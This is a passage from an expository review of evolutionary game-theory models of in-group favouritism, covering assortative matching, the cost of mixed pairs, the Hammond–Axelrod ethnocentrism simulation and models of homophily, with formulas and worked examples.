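Under the new matching process, a person has probability *p* of meeting someone who follows the same strategy, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A strategy specifies which groups a person helps. For example, both Christians and Muslims can follow the strategy "help only Christians". A Christian who follows it is a parochial cooperator, and a Muslim who follows it is a reverse cooperator. In the paper's example of the church and the mosque, egoists gather in bars and clubs.

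As before, *b* and *c* are the benefit and cost of help. Let *s* be the share of the population in a person's own group, and *H* the share that helps members of that group. Let *k* be the proportion of people following the person's strategy who belong to the person's own group.

| Rule | Payoff with someone who follows the same strategy | Average payoff with a random person |
|---|---|---|
| Universal cooperator | *b* − *c* | *Hb* − *c* |
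| Parochial cooperator | *b* − *kc* | *Hb* − *sc* |
| Reverse cooperator | −(1 − *k*)*c* | *Hb* − (1 − *s*)*c* |
| Egoist | 0 | *Hb* |

The expected payoff is *p* times the first column plus (1 − *p*) times the second. A parochial Christian at the church always receives help but gives it only when the partner is also a Christian, so the average cost there is *kc*. In random meetings, all four rules yield the same benefit, as in the baseline.

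Reverse cooperators and universal cooperators die out whatever the value of *p*. Reverse cooperators never earn more than egoists when each meets someone who follows the same strategy, and they earn less in random meetings. Universal cooperators are at the same disadvantage compared with parochial cooperators, who give up nothing to help outsiders. This disadvantage is small when people sort strongly. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1, *p* = 0.9 and groups of 70% and 30%, universal cooperators earn only 0.03 less than parochial cooperators in the majority and 0.07 less in the minority, once reverse cooperators have disappeared.

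### The group-size threshold

When there are no reverse cooperators left, everyone who helps only Christians is a Christian, so *k* = 1. The remaining contest is between parochial cooperators and egoists. Parochial cooperators earn *b* − *c* more when they meet someone with the same strategy, and *sc* less on average in random meetings. They therefore do better overall when

*p*(*b* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)*sc*,

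which is the same as

*p* > *sc* / (*b* − (1 − *s*)*c*).

In their October 2021 discussion paper, Bilancini and colleagues gave the second term of the denominator the wrong sign, which would make the thresholds for the two groups about 0.21 and 0.08. They had corrected it by May 2022, and the formula is also correct in the journal article. With the correct sign, the thresholds are about 0.26 for the majority and 0.13 for the minority, which gives three possible outcomes.

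| Value of *p* | Majority | Minority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.13 | Egoists | Egoists | At *p* = 0.1, everyone earns 0 |
| 0.13 to 0.26 | Egoists | Parochial cooperators | At *p* = 0.2, the majority earns 0 and the minority 0.88 |
| Above 0.26 | Parochial cooperators | Parochial cooperators | At *p* = 0.5, the majority earns 1.7 and the minority 1.3 |

Each outcome is stable in the strong sense that the population ends up there from any starting mix in which every strategy has some followers in both groups.

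The smaller group turns parochial sooner because its parochial cooperators help egoists less often. Suppose that *p* is 0.2 and a few parochial cooperators appear among egoists. They gain 0.4 on average from meeting each other. The other 80% of their meetings are random. In the majority, 70% of these random meetings are with fellow members, and parochial cooperators lose 0.56 on average by helping them, which leaves them 0.16 behind the egoists. In the minority, only 30% of random meetings are with fellow members, so parochial cooperators lose 0.24 and end up 0.16 ahead. These differences stay the same as parochial cooperation spreads, because egoists receive as much help in random meetings as parochial cooperators in the same group do.

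If a single group made up the whole population, *s* would be 1 and the threshold would be *c*/*b*, as in Bergstrom's condition for cooperation. In the example this is 1/3, which is higher than either group's threshold. Visible divisions can therefore support some cooperation at levels of assortment that would be too low to support it without them.

Bilancini and colleagues examine how group sizes affect how often people help each other. At *p* = 0.2, only the minority cooperates, and people help in about 13% of their meetings. If the majority split into two visible groups of 35% each, both new groups would have a threshold of about 0.15 and turn parochial, and people would help in about 47% of meetings. Splitting the minority in two would instead reduce the figure to about 10%, because its members would stop helping each other across the new division. If the minority grew from 30% to 40%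 of the population, for example through immigration, people would help in about 21% of meetings, though only the minority would benefit directly. When both groups are parochial, people cooperate more if the groups are more unequal in size, because random meetings then more often pair members of the same group.

These comparisons hold *p* constant. If members of a small group have more trouble finding each other, splitting a group also lowers *p*, and the gain may disappear.

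The paper also keeps group sizes constant, which Bilancini and colleagues acknowledge may be reasonable only over a fairly short period. If more successful groups grew, the parochial minority at *p* = 0.2 would grow until it made up half the population. Beyond that point, its own threshold would exceed 0.2, and egoism would start to spread within it.

### Why egoists stay away from the church

When both groups are parochial, sorting by strategy has the same effect as sorting by group. At *p* = 0.5, majority members meet their own group 85% of the time and minority members meet theirs 65% of the time, compared with 70% and 30% under random meetings. This separation comes from people gathering with others who behave as they do. An observer might conclude that people prefer their own group, although nobody in the model chooses partners by group.

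But an egoistic Christian would do much better at the church than at the bar. With *p* = 0.5 and both groups parochial, a Christian egoist in the 70% majority earns 1.05, all of it from random meetings. An egoist who went to church and met parochial Christians in the other half of all meetings would earn 2.55, compared with 1.7 for the parochial Christians. The model rules this out by assuming that egoists sort with egoists. Newton's objection to fixed assortativity applies here too, because an egoist gains by leaving other egoists. The threshold is therefore informative only where something keeps egoists away, such as a congregation that expects visible sacrifices or expels members who never help.

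### Which strategies count as the same

In this model, a parochial Christian and a parochial Muslim meet only by chance because their strategies differ, even though each helps only their own group. The parochial Christian is more likely to meet a Muslim who shares the strategy of helping only Christians. Bilancini and colleagues define strategies this way partly to allow for people who prefer other cultures to their own, a phenomenon known as cultural cringe.

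People could also sort by their attitude to their own group. Families of both faiths who believe in looking after their own might stay in the old quarter of a town, while people who help everyone move to a newer district. Bilancini and colleagues do not analyse this case, but one could do so with a small change to their payoffs.

Suppose that parochial cooperators of both groups gather in one place, in the same proportions as in the population. When one of them meets another there, the partner belongs to the same group with probability *s*, and they help each other. Otherwise, neither helps. The parochial cooperator's advantage over an egoist of the same group is then

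*ps*(*b* − *c*) − (1 − *p*)*sc* = *s*(*pb* − *c*).

Universal cooperators still meet each other elsewhere, and their advantage over an egoist is

*p*(*b* − *c*) − (1 − *p*)*c* = *pb* − *c*.

Since *s* is less than 1, universal cooperators do better than parochial cooperators whenever *p* is above *c*/*b*, which is 1/3 in the example. When *p* is below *c*/*b*, egoists do better than both. Parochial cooperation is never the best rule, and group size no longer affects the threshold. At *p* = 0.5, the advantages over an egoist are as follows.

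| | Parochial cooperators of each group gather separately | Parochial cooperators of both groups gather together |
|---|---|---|
| Universal cooperator | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Parochial cooperator in the majority | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Parochial cooperator in the minority | 0.85 | 0.15 |

This reversal requires parochial cooperators from both groups to gather in the old quarter, but their proportions there need not match the population exactly. At *p* = 0.5, parochial Christians in the majority do worse than universal cooperators if Muslims make up more than 15% of the parochial cooperators in the old quarter. Parochial Muslims do worse if Christians make up more than 35%. Parochial cooperators can still invade a population of universal cooperators, as they do in the original model, if the first ones all come from one group, because they then meet only each other in the old quarter.

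Bilancini and colleagues expect their results to hold if people with similar strategies also meet more often than they would by chance, as long as people with identical strategies meet most often. But it matters which strategies count as identical. Churches and mosques separate parochial people by faith, while a conservative neighbourhood may bring parochial people of both faiths together, so the model fits some societies better than others.

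### When mixed pairs bear a cost

People can also sort by whether they cooperate, regardless of whom they cooperate with. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Wu (2018), in *The interplay of cultural intolerance and action-assortativity for the emergence of cooperation*, assume that with probability *p* cooperators meet cooperators and defectors meet defectors, and that all other meetings are random. In their model, nobody can treat partners differently because of their group, so everyone is either a universal cooperator or an egoist.

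The paper makes this restriction mainly because many countries have laws against discrimination. It adds that behaviour that depends on the partner's group may fail if it is more burdensome to sustain than treating everyone alike. In the later model, where parochial cooperators could be as little as 0.03 ahead of universal cooperators, even a slight extra burden would reverse the result.

Groups matter in the 2018 model because each partner in a mixed pair bears a cost *d*. The partners may, for instance, speak different languages or observe different days of rest. If *d* is 0, Bergstrom's condition alone determines whether everyone cooperates or everyone defects. A positive *d* can change the outcome, even though it is the same for cooperators and defectors, because a person's behavior affects how many outsiders that person meets.

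Let *u* be the share of outsiders among cooperators and *v* the share of outsiders among defectors, from the point of view of someone in a particular group. That person does better by cooperating when

*p*(*b* − *d*(*u* − *v*)) > *c*.

Random meetings do not affect the comparison because they bring the same number of outsiders either way.

Now suppose that all Christians cooperate and all Muslims defect. A Christian who started to defect would meet Muslim defectors instead of Christian cooperators in the non-random meetings, losing both *b* and *d* each time but saving *c* in every meeting. Christians therefore continue to cooperate if *p*(*b* + *d*) is at least *c*. A Muslim who started to cooperate would gain *b* in those meetings but would have to bear *d*, so Muslims continue to defect if *p*(*b* − *d*) is no more than *c*. If *d* is less than *b*, both conditions hold when

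*c*/(*b* + *d*) ≤ *p* ≤ *c*/(*b* − *d*).

The same range applies if Muslims cooperate and Christians defect. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *d* = 1, it runs from 0.25 to 0.5.

Both groups can also behave alike. If *m* is the majority's share of the population, universal cooperation is stable when *p* is at least *c*/(*b* − *md*), and universal defection is stable when *p* is at most *c*/(*b* + *md*). These conditions depend on the majority's share because a few minority members who break with the common behaviour can meet each other and avoid the majority. With a majority of 70%, the two limits are about 0.43 and 0.27. When *p* is between these limits, an outcome is stable only if one group cooperates and the other defects. This interval widens as the groups become more unequal in size.

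In these outcomes, behaviour matches group membership perfectly even though nobody favours their own group. People conform to their group because doing so helps them avoid outsiders.

#### Effects on welfare

Bilancini and colleagues measure welfare as the sum of everyone's payoffs. The following table shows the average payoff per person, again with a majority of 70%, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1.

| Stable outcome | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.4 |
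|---|---|---|
| No cost of mixed pairs | 0 (everyone defects) | 2 (everyone cooperates) |
| Cost of 1, majority cooperates | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| Cost of 1, minority cooperates | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The cost makes society better off at *p* = 0.3, where it leads one group to cooperate when otherwise nobody would, but worse off at *p* = 0.4, where it leads one group to stop cooperating.

Universal cooperation does not always give the highest average welfare when mixed pairs bear a cost. In this example, 42% of pairs are mixed under either random pairing or universal cooperation. If only the majority cooperates, the share falls to (1 − *p*) × 42%. The benefit of having fewer mixed pairs outweighs the lost cooperation when *dp* > (*b* − *c*)/(2*m*). With *d* = 2 and *p* = 0.8, average welfare is 1.23 if only the majority cooperates and 1.16 if everyone does, and both outcomes are stable.

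The best outcome is still for everyone to cooperate and for mixed pairs to face no penalty. Bilancini and colleagues consider increasing the penalty only where that outcome cannot be reached, and only for differences such as language or customs. They exclude hatred, which they say would cause huge social losses.

They also allow *d* to be psychological, which is a difficulty for an evolutionary explanation. An interpreter's fee is a material loss, so it would influence which behaviour spreads. Unease with outsiders would influence this only if people copied those who seemed happiest rather than those who were most successful.

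The model also does not show that the cooperating group would prosper. Bilancini and colleagues speculate that, if group sizes could change, the cooperating culture would spread at the expense of the other. In the example with *p* = 0.3 and *d* = 1, this holds if the majority cooperates, since its members earn 1.16 and the minority earns 0.98. If the minority cooperates, however, the defecting culture would spread, since the minority earns only 0.04 and the majority earns 0.42. The minority earns less because its members meet outsiders more often and also help them without receiving anything in return.

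#### Unequal costs and other ways of meeting

Mixed pairs may lower payoffs more for one group than for the other. Suppose they reduce a majority member's payoff by 2 and a minority member's by 0.5. Cooperation by the majority alone is then stable for *p* between 0.2 and 0.4, while cooperation by the minority alone is stable whenever *p* is above about 0.29. As *p* rises, the majority is at first more likely to cooperate, because its members have more to gain from avoiding outsiders. At higher values of *p*, minority members benefit from cooperating even in mixed pairs, so majority members can avoid them only by defecting.

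Bilancini and colleagues also consider people who meet their own group more often than chance for reasons unrelated to behaviour, such as where they live. If a fraction *q* of all meetings is within the group for such reasons, the cost *d* in the conditions for stability becomes (1 − *q*)*d*. With *q* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, the range in which one group cooperates and the other defects shrinks from 0.25–0.5 to about 0.29–0.4. People who already live apart have less need to avoid outsiders through their behaviour. If *p* is 0, everyone defects however often people meet their own group.

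Assortment may also depend on how many people cooperate. In another version, people meet at random, and a pair is more likely to form if both behave alike. A few cooperators in a population of defectors then rarely find each other, so universal defection is always stable. Universal cooperation is never stable, because a rare defector nearly always ends up with a cooperator. But one group can cooperate while the other defects. If people who behave alike always form a pair and people who behave differently do so 30% of the time, the index of assortativity is about 0.47 for groups that make up 70% and 30% of the population, which is within the stable range for a cost of 1.

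Bilancini and colleagues suggest that their model could help explain why segregated groups in the United States differ in schooling and employment despite laws against discrimination. But when both groups bear the same cost, either could be the one that cooperates, so the model cannot explain why a particular group does worse. Residential segregation also weakens the mechanism, because where neighbourhoods already keep the groups apart, *q* is high and people gain little from behaving differently to avoid each other.

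## Inherited markers and local interaction

In the models of Bilancini and colleagues, a person's group and rule of conduct have separate origins. But children often get both from the same parent, and many later live near that parent, so their neighbours are likely to share their group and their behaviour. "Own kind" still means the visible group here, but the group's mark is useful mainly as a sign of common ancestry, and so of a shared rule.

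### The simulation

Hammond and Axelrod (2006) describe the best-known model of this process, a computer simulation, in *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*. It runs on a 50-by-50 grid whose opposite edges join, so every cell has four neighbours. Each individual inherits three traits: one of four colours, whether it helps neighbours of its own colour, and whether it helps neighbours of other colours. Universal cooperators help all neighbours, parochial cooperators help only their own colour, reverse cooperators help only other colours, and egoists help nobody. Individuals of any colour can have any of these strategies, and they do not remember past meetings or choose partners.

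The grid starts out empty, and each round has four steps:

1. A newcomer with random traits arrives in a random empty cell.
2. Everyone starts with a 12% chance of reproducing and plays the donation game once with each neighbour. Helping lowers the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbour's by 3.
3. In random order, individuals reproduce with the resulting probability, if there is an empty cell next to them for the offspring. The offspring copies its parent, but each trait has a 0.5% chance of mutating.
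4. Each individual dies with a probability of 10%.

In Hammond and Axelrod's companion paper, *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism*, parochial cooperators average 75% of the population over the last 100 of 2,000 rounds, universal cooperators 15%, egoists 8% and reverse cooperators 2%. Without selection, each would make up about 25%.

In an earlier account of the model, *The Evolution of Ethnocentric Behavior* (2003), Axelrod and Hammond report that 79% of interactions are between individuals of the same colour. About 90% of these are cooperative, compared with 16% of interactions between different colours. They also halved and doubled the cost of helping, the number of colours, the width of the grid, and the rates of mutation and arrival. The share of parochial cooperators ranged from 62% when the cost was doubled to 83% when the mutation rate was halved. It remained above two thirds when individuals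 were wrong 10% of the time about whether a neighbour shared their colour.

Cooperation also evolved when Hammond and Axelrod started with a grid full of egoists instead of an empty one and let new traits appear only by mutation. Cooperators of one kind or the other eventually made up 91% of the population.

### The green-beard problem

Cheats can exploit a visible mark that attracts help. Biologists illustrate this problem with an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. William Hamilton proposed the idea in 1964, and Richard Dawkins later added the example of the green beard. Like the secret handshake, the beard benefits its carriers until mutants that have it but help nobody appear and take over.

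In the simulation, a blue egoist can cheat blue parochial cooperators in this way, and colour alone does not protect them. When Hammond and Axelrod kept the four colours but let individuals meet at random, only 22% of the population were cooperators of either kind, and individuals helped in about 15% of cases.

Loyalty to their own colour explains little of why some parochial cooperators remain under random meetings. With four colours, they are about twice as common as reverse cooperators, but with two colours, each makes up about 15% of the population. As in the baseline, parochial cooperators do better only when they help fewer people, which happens with four colours because their own colour makes up a smaller part of the population.

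### How neighbourhoods link marker and behaviour

A lone egoist does well on the grid at first. A blue egoist with four blue parochial neighbours has a 24% chance of reproducing, compared with 20% for a parochial cooperator whose four neighbours all share its colour and rule. But the egoist's offspring settle next to it and inherit its behaviour, so egoists soon have mostly egoists for neighbours. An egoist with no one to exploit has only the basic 12% chance.

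What happens next depends on the borders between regions. Suppose two full regions meet along a straight line, so everyone on the border has three neighbours from their own region and one from the other. The table gives their chances of reproducing, assuming that receiving help adds 3 points.

| Regions that meet | Cost of 1 | Cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal cooperators / egoists of any colour | 17% / 15% | 13% / 15% |
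| Parochial cooperators / egoists of the same colour | 17% / 15% | 13% / 15% |
| Parochial cooperators / egoists of another colour | 18% / 12% | 15% / 12% |
| Parochial cooperators / universal cooperators of another colour | 21% / 17% | 18% / 13% |

Cooperators who help the egoists across the border gain 3*b* − 4*c*, while those egoists gain *b*, so the cooperators are ahead only if *c* is less than half of *b*. Parochial cooperators facing egoists of another colour gain 3*b* − 3*c*, while the egoists gain nothing, so the cooperators are ahead whenever *c* is less than *b*. Borders in the simulation are ragged and have gaps, but this simple calculation comes fairly close to the simulation's results. Hammond and Axelrod found that without colours, cooperators can make up half the population only if the cost is at most 47% of the benefit. With colours, the limit rises to 78%.

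Blue cheats therefore face their toughest competition from red, green and yellow parochial cooperators, who give them nothing. Reverse cooperators do worst because they get no help in their own region and help parochial cooperators across the border. At a cost of 1, they are left with 11%, compared with 21% for their neighbours.

Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen (2004), in *Altruism via Kin-Selection Strategies That Rely on Arbitrary Tags*, measured the link between colour and behaviour in a version of the model where the population stays at 2,000 and offspring take the nearest free cell. By Hamilton's rule, helping spreads when the relatedness *r* between helper and recipient exceeds *c*/*b*, which is 1/3, as in Bergstrom's condition. Here *r* measures how much more alike the two are, in the trait that governs helping, than two random members of the population.

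After 25 generations, *r* was about 0.63 between neighbours of the same colour and close to zero between neighbours of different colours. Selection therefore favoured helping only neighbours of the same colour. By the end of the runs, *r* within a colour had fallen to 0.33, almost exactly the threshold. Axelrod and colleagues explain that as regions grow, offspring settle further from their parents, so neighbours are less closely related. This weakens selection for helping and allows some egoists to persist.

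### How parochial cooperators overtake universal ones

Parochial and universal cooperators behave identically inside a region of one colour, so neither has much of an advantage while the grid is sparsely populated. In 50 runs of the simulation, universal cooperators took a clear early lead in 16, parochial cooperators did in 16, and neither did in 18. The grid filled up after about 300 rounds, and parochial cooperators then pulled ahead in every run. They did so by about the same time even when the first 20 arrivals were all universal cooperators.

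Parochial cooperators might outnumber universal cooperators because they are better at resisting egoists, or because they profit directly from universal cooperators of other colours. Shultz, Hartshorn and Kaznatcheev found evidence for direct exploitation in *Why Is Ethnocentrism More Common Than Humanitarianism?*, and later runs support this. Once the grid is full, universal cooperators decline as parochial cooperators increase, and changes in the number of egoists account for essentially none of the relationship.

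Universal cooperators also do well when egoists are their only competitors. They average 1,517 individuals to the egoists' 143, while parochial cooperators in the same position average 1,414 to 157. But this comparison favors universal cooperators, because the program ignores mutations that would produce an excluded rule. A universal cooperator therefore has to change two traits at once to become an egoist, while a parochial cooperator has to change only one.

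Kaznatcheev and Shultz, in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One's Children Close Fuels It*, removed colours from the simulation, which left no parochial cooperators to exploit anyone. Cooperation still declined once the grid was full, unless helping took little from the helper. They concluded that parochial cooperators mainly use universal cooperators' help to stay numerous, rather than suppressing them, and that universal cooperators have no comparable way to keep up their numbers. This fits the border calculation, in which parochial cooperators lead universal cooperators of another colour by 4 points when helping takes 1 point from the helper. Three of these points come from the help that parochial cooperators receive, and one from what universal cooperators lose by giving it.

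### Whether markers create cooperation

Kaznatcheev and Shultz also ran the simulation with offspring placed in random cells, and cooperation did not emerge with or without colours. When offspring stayed near their parents, cooperation emerged with or without colours and reached about the same peak. Colours mattered only later, when regions began to collide. When the benefit of cooperation was twice its cost, the final levels of cooperation with and without colours differed by more than 40%, but when the benefit was four times the cost, they differed by less than 10%. Kaznatcheev and Shultz therefore conclude that cooperation emerges because offspring live near their parents, and that markers then maintain it.

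*The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (Bausch, 2015) goes further and reports that more cooperation evolves when the model has no groups at all. Hammond and Axelrod's figures help explain how both results can be right. At the standard cost of helping, individuals help in 75% of cases without colour markers and 74% with them. If the cost doubles, the figures are 14% and 56%. Markers let cooperators refuse help to egoists of other colours, but parochial cooperators of different colours also refuse to help each other. When the cost is low, this lost cooperation cancels out the benefit of protection, so a small change in the model could make markers either raise or lower cooperation.

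How much colour matters depends on more than the cost of helping. At the standard cost, 91% of interactions in the version by Axelrod and colleagues are cooperative with four distinguishable colours, but only 16% are when all colours look alike. That version keeps the grid 80% full, whereas the standard simulation settles at a little over 60%. On a more crowded grid, offspring have to settle further from their parents, so proximity is a less reliable sign of who will cooperate, and colour probably adds more information.

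### A preference for relatives

In Hammond and Axelrod's simulation, colour is a rather accurate indicator of relatedness, although they call it weak and possibly deceptive. Two neighbours of the same colour have an 89% chance of descending from the same original arrival, and two neighbours who descend from the same arrival have a 95% chance of sharing a colour. Parochial cooperators thus avoid helping many unrelated neighbours and rarely refuse to help a relative.

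If some individuals can recognise common descent directly and help only their relatives, they grow to 76% of the population, and parochial cooperators fall to 16%. With more colours, fewer unrelated individuals share one, and helping by colour and helping by descent work almost equally well once there are about 36 colours. If colour becomes a poor guide to ancestry, parochial cooperators lose their advantage over universal cooperators, who overtake them when offspring have a 30% chance of changing colour.

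This is a serious objection to using the simulation to explain ethnic favouritism. A language or religion can have millions of speakers or followers, most of them strangers to each other. In the simulation, 43% of an individual's neighbours are its own parent or offspring, and most of the rest are more distant relatives. The result shows that a crude mark can guide help towards relatives when no better guide is available, but it doesn't explain why people would favour a stranger with the same mark.

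### Beyond the neighbourhood

Axelrod and Hammond tested how much the result depends on locality by relaxing one part of it at a time.

| Version | Parochial cooperators | Cooperative behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76% | 74% |
| Offspring settle in random cells | 9% | 5% |
| Individuals interact with random partners | 25% | 22% |

Widespread cooperation therefore requires both kinds of locality. A cooperator cannot benefit from living among its relatives if its partners are chosen at random. If individuals settle at random, they still interact with their neighbours, but those neighbours are no longer likely to be relatives.

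Cooperation falls less when only some interactions are random. When half of all interactions were with random partners, Hammond and Axelrod found that individuals still helped in 58% of cases with colours and 44% without. The result also weakens gradually as neighbourhoods grow. Parochial cooperators do best with six neighbours, when they make up 77% of the population, and are as common as egoists at sixteen. On a network where most links are local but a few reach across the population, they can remain the largest type with up to 20 neighbours, which is still far fewer people than most humans deal with.

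Letting individuals meet anyone but favour partners of their own colour doesn't help parochial cooperators. With four colours and about half of early meetings within a colour, egoists make up 63% of the final population and parochial cooperators 16%. A stronger tendency to meet one's own colour reduces the share of parochial cooperators to 11%. As in Wu's model, meeting others with the same label barely helps rare cooperators if most of those others are egoists.

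*Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han, 2025) describes an earlier study in which individuals could also migrate within the grid. Migration weakened parochial cooperation only if the moves were long enough. Newcomers from outside weakened it further, especially when many arrived at once, but it generally remained the most successful rule. Short moves presumably had little effect because an individual who moves only a few cells may still be among relatives.

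### Gaps in the landscape

Zhang and colleagues' own model has no movement, and 30% of the cells are permanently empty, as if some land were uninhabitable. Individuals copy the neighbour with the highest payoff. They play the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and each gains *b* if either clears the road. If both shovel, they share the cost *c*, and if only one does, that driver bears all of it. Unlike in the donation game, a driver does better by shovelling than by staying put when the other won't help.

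The outcome depends on how the empty cells are arranged. With two colours and widely scattered empty cells, universal and parochial cooperators can coexist in large, stable clusters of each type if *c* is less than about two thirds of *b*. If the same number of empty cells form large blocks, universal cooperators almost disappear, and parochial cooperators share the grid with egoists. Egoists take over when *c* is above roughly three quarters of *b*.

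More colours can help universal cooperators. With eight colours, scattered gaps and a cost of about 18% of the benefit, they reach nearly 90% of the population. This is probably because, when individuals start in random places, seven eighths of a parochial cooperator's neighbours have another colour. Two parochial cooperators of different colours both refuse to shovel and get nothing, while two universal cooperators clear the road. But if the cost rises to two thirds of the benefit, parochial cooperators dominate however the gaps are arranged and however many colours there are. Reverse cooperators can also survive, and make up about a quarter of the population in one case with two colours and a very high cost.

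These results show that local interaction does not always favour parochial cooperation. They cannot show what gaps would do in Hammond and Axelrod's simulation, because the game and the way behaviour spreads are different.

### Markers without neighbourhoods

Markers can support cooperation in a well-mixed population, where anyone can meet anyone, only if something else keeps cooperators together, such as better recognition of relatives. If individuals in Hammond and Axelrod's simulation meet at random but can identify relatives, those who help only relatives are about as common as egoists. Their share rises to 64% if individuals also live and reproduce ten times more slowly, and so interact more over a lifetime.

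A steady supply of new markers may also sustain parochial cooperation. In a 2012 model of in-group favouritism by Feng Fu and colleagues, people can follow any of the four rules. They copy the behaviour and group membership of those who are more successful, and occasionally try a new group or rule at random. Parochial cooperation can succeed if there are many groups and people change group much more often than they change their rule. A parochial cooperator who moves to an empty group leaves the old group's cheats behind. Those who copy this person then help each other until an egoist appears among them, and by that time other cooperators may have moved to other empty groups.

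The two kinds of model therefore depend on opposite assumptions about how markers change. On the grid, a marker is useful as a sign of ancestry, so offspring must reliably inherit it from their parent. In Fu and colleagues' model, markers must change faster than behaviour so that cooperators can escape. Their mathematical results also apply only when payoff differences have little effect on whom people copy, whereas in Hammond and Axelrod's simulation, help from neighbours can double an individual's chance of reproducing.

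Parochial cooperators succeed more easily in the snowdrift game than in the donation game because a snowdrift player who meets an egoist earns more by helping than by refusing. Zhang and colleagues analyse a well-mixed version of the snowdrift game, again assuming that payoffs have little effect on copying and that new rules appear rarely. They find that parochial cooperators are the most common type and reverse cooperators the least common, even with only two markers. Universal cooperators outnumber egoists if the benefit is more than one and a half times the cost.

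## Group size, search costs and gains from outside partners

In Wang and Wu's fishing village, parochial people lose nothing by turning outsiders away. In other settings, people who refuse outsiders may have to wait for an insider, and they give up any benefit that only an outsider could have brought. "Own kind" here means the visible group, except in one example from Wang and Wu.

### What a refusal costs

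The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from a published model. Suppose that everyone looks for one business partner and meets candidates at random. A partner from the same group yields *v* and a partner from outside yields *v* + *g*, where *g* can be negative. Each meeting takes up time worth *k*. If a person's group has a share *s* of the population, someone who accepts only insiders needs 1/*s* meetings on average and earns *v* − *k*/*s*. Someone who takes the first candidate earns *v* + (1 − *s*)*g* − *k* on average, provided that outsiders are willing. The refuser is behind by

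(1 − *s*)(*g* + *k*/*s*).

The second bracket is the loss from turning away one outsider, which is the outsider's extra yield plus the loss from waiting longer for an insider. Refusers do worse whenever *g* is greater than −*k*/*s*, which is always true if outsiders are at least as productive as insiders. They do better only if an outsider's yield falls short of an insider's by more than the loss from waiting, as can happen when mixed pairs get a lower payoff.

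With *v* = 10 and *k* = 0.3, the average payoffs are as follows.

| Extra yield of an outsider | Minority of 30%: refuses outsiders | Minority of 30%: accepts anyone | Majority of 70%: refuses outsiders | Majority of 70%: accepts anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9 | 8.3 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| 0 | 9 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 9 | 11.1 | 9.6 | 10.3 |

When outsiders are just as productive, refusing them lowers a minority member's payoff by 0.7 and a majority member's by 0.13. In a group that makes up 1% of the population, someone who refuses outsiders would need 100 meetings on average to find a partner from their own group, and that time would be worth three times as much as the partner. In the donation game with sorting by strategy, small groups became parochial more easily than large ones, but nobody in that model could refuse a partner.

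The loss also depends on how many outsiders accept partners from the other group. If only some do, an open-minded person has an advantage under the same condition as before, but a smaller one. With *g* = 0, the minority member's advantage falls from 0.7 to 0.19 if one outsider in ten is willing, and to zero if none are. Once both groups refuse each other completely, a lone open-minded person gains no extra partners, so selection stops acting against refusal until a few open-minded people appear in both groups.

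### Similar and dissimilar partners

Fu, Nowak and colleagues (2012), in *The Evolution of Homophily*, ask which partner preference would evolve if similar and dissimilar pairs earned different amounts. Everyone in their model inherits one of *M* visible marks and a probability *p* of wanting a partner with the same mark at any given meeting. Otherwise, they want a partner with a different mark. Two people interact only if each is the kind of partner the other wants. Similar partners earn *a* each, dissimilar partners earn *b* each, and people who do not interact earn nothing. People who communicate in the same way may work together better, which would make *a* larger. Specialisation would make *b* larger, as when a farmer trades with a baker.

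Group size also affects whether a group gains from wanting only similar partners. Suppose 70 people have one mark and 30 have another, and in each case members of the other group want a similar partner half the time. The group of 70 does better if all its members want only similar partners than if they all want only different ones when *a* is more than about 0.22*b*. For the group of 30, *a* must be more than about 1.21*b*. These thresholds compare whole groups, however, and an individual who wants only similar partners earns nothing in a group whose other members all want different ones.

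When marks and preferences evolve together, and payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, the average person comes to prefer similar partners if *a* > *Kb*, where

*K* = *ν*(*μ* + *ν* + 2)(*M* − 1) / [*ν*(*μ* + *ν* + 2) + (*μ* + 2*ν* + 3)*M*].

Here *μ* and *ν* are the expected numbers of mutations per generation in preference and in marks. With four marks and three expected mutations of each kind, *K* is 1, so the preference that evolves is for whichever kind of pair earns more. With two marks, *K* is 0.5. With four marks but only one expected mutation in marks, *K* is about 0.47, so a preference for similar partners can evolve even if dissimilar pairs earn twice as much. When marks rarely change, a single mark tends to dominate the population, and people who want similar partners find them nearly everywhere.

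Ramazi, Cao and Weissing (2016), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Homophily and Heterophily*, dispute this explanation of homophily. They note that the average *p* in Fu and colleagues' results is often only 0.51 or 0.52. More fundamentally, they object that people in the main model can become more open to one kind of partner only by becoming less open to the other. Accepting everybody would be better, since any interaction earns more than none. In an extension, Fu and colleagues let the two tendencies evolve separately and found that the tendency to accept similar partners was higher on average under the same condition, *a* > *Kb*. But according to Ramazi and colleagues, the supplementary analysis also shows that accepting everybody does better than either kind of selectiveness.

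Ramazi and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 individuals and ten marks. When individuals could accept only similar partners or only different ones, accepting only similar partners usually won from an equal start only if *a* was more than about seven times *b*. They then added individuals who accepted anyone. If *b* was larger than *a*, those who accepted only similar partners disappeared. If *a* was larger, they survived, but one mark spread to the whole population, so no different partners remained for them to refuse. When the simulation assigned marks at random at birth, so that no mark could spread by inheritance, accepting everyone won regardless of the payoffs.

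Individuals who accepted only partners with different marks were harder to eliminate, and when *b* was larger they persisted alongside those who accepted anyone. They always earned less than unselective individuals with the same mark. But they tended to carry rarer marks, so more of the individuals they met had different marks, and this made up for the loss.

These models penalize refusal more than real life often does. Someone who turns down a partner earns nothing from that meeting, and refusing does not improve their chances of finding a better partner later. In the calculation above, someone who refuses keeps looking and can earn more overall if insiders are sufficiently more productive and the wait is short. The simulations are therefore strong evidence against refusing equally good outsiders, but weaker evidence against waiting for better insiders.

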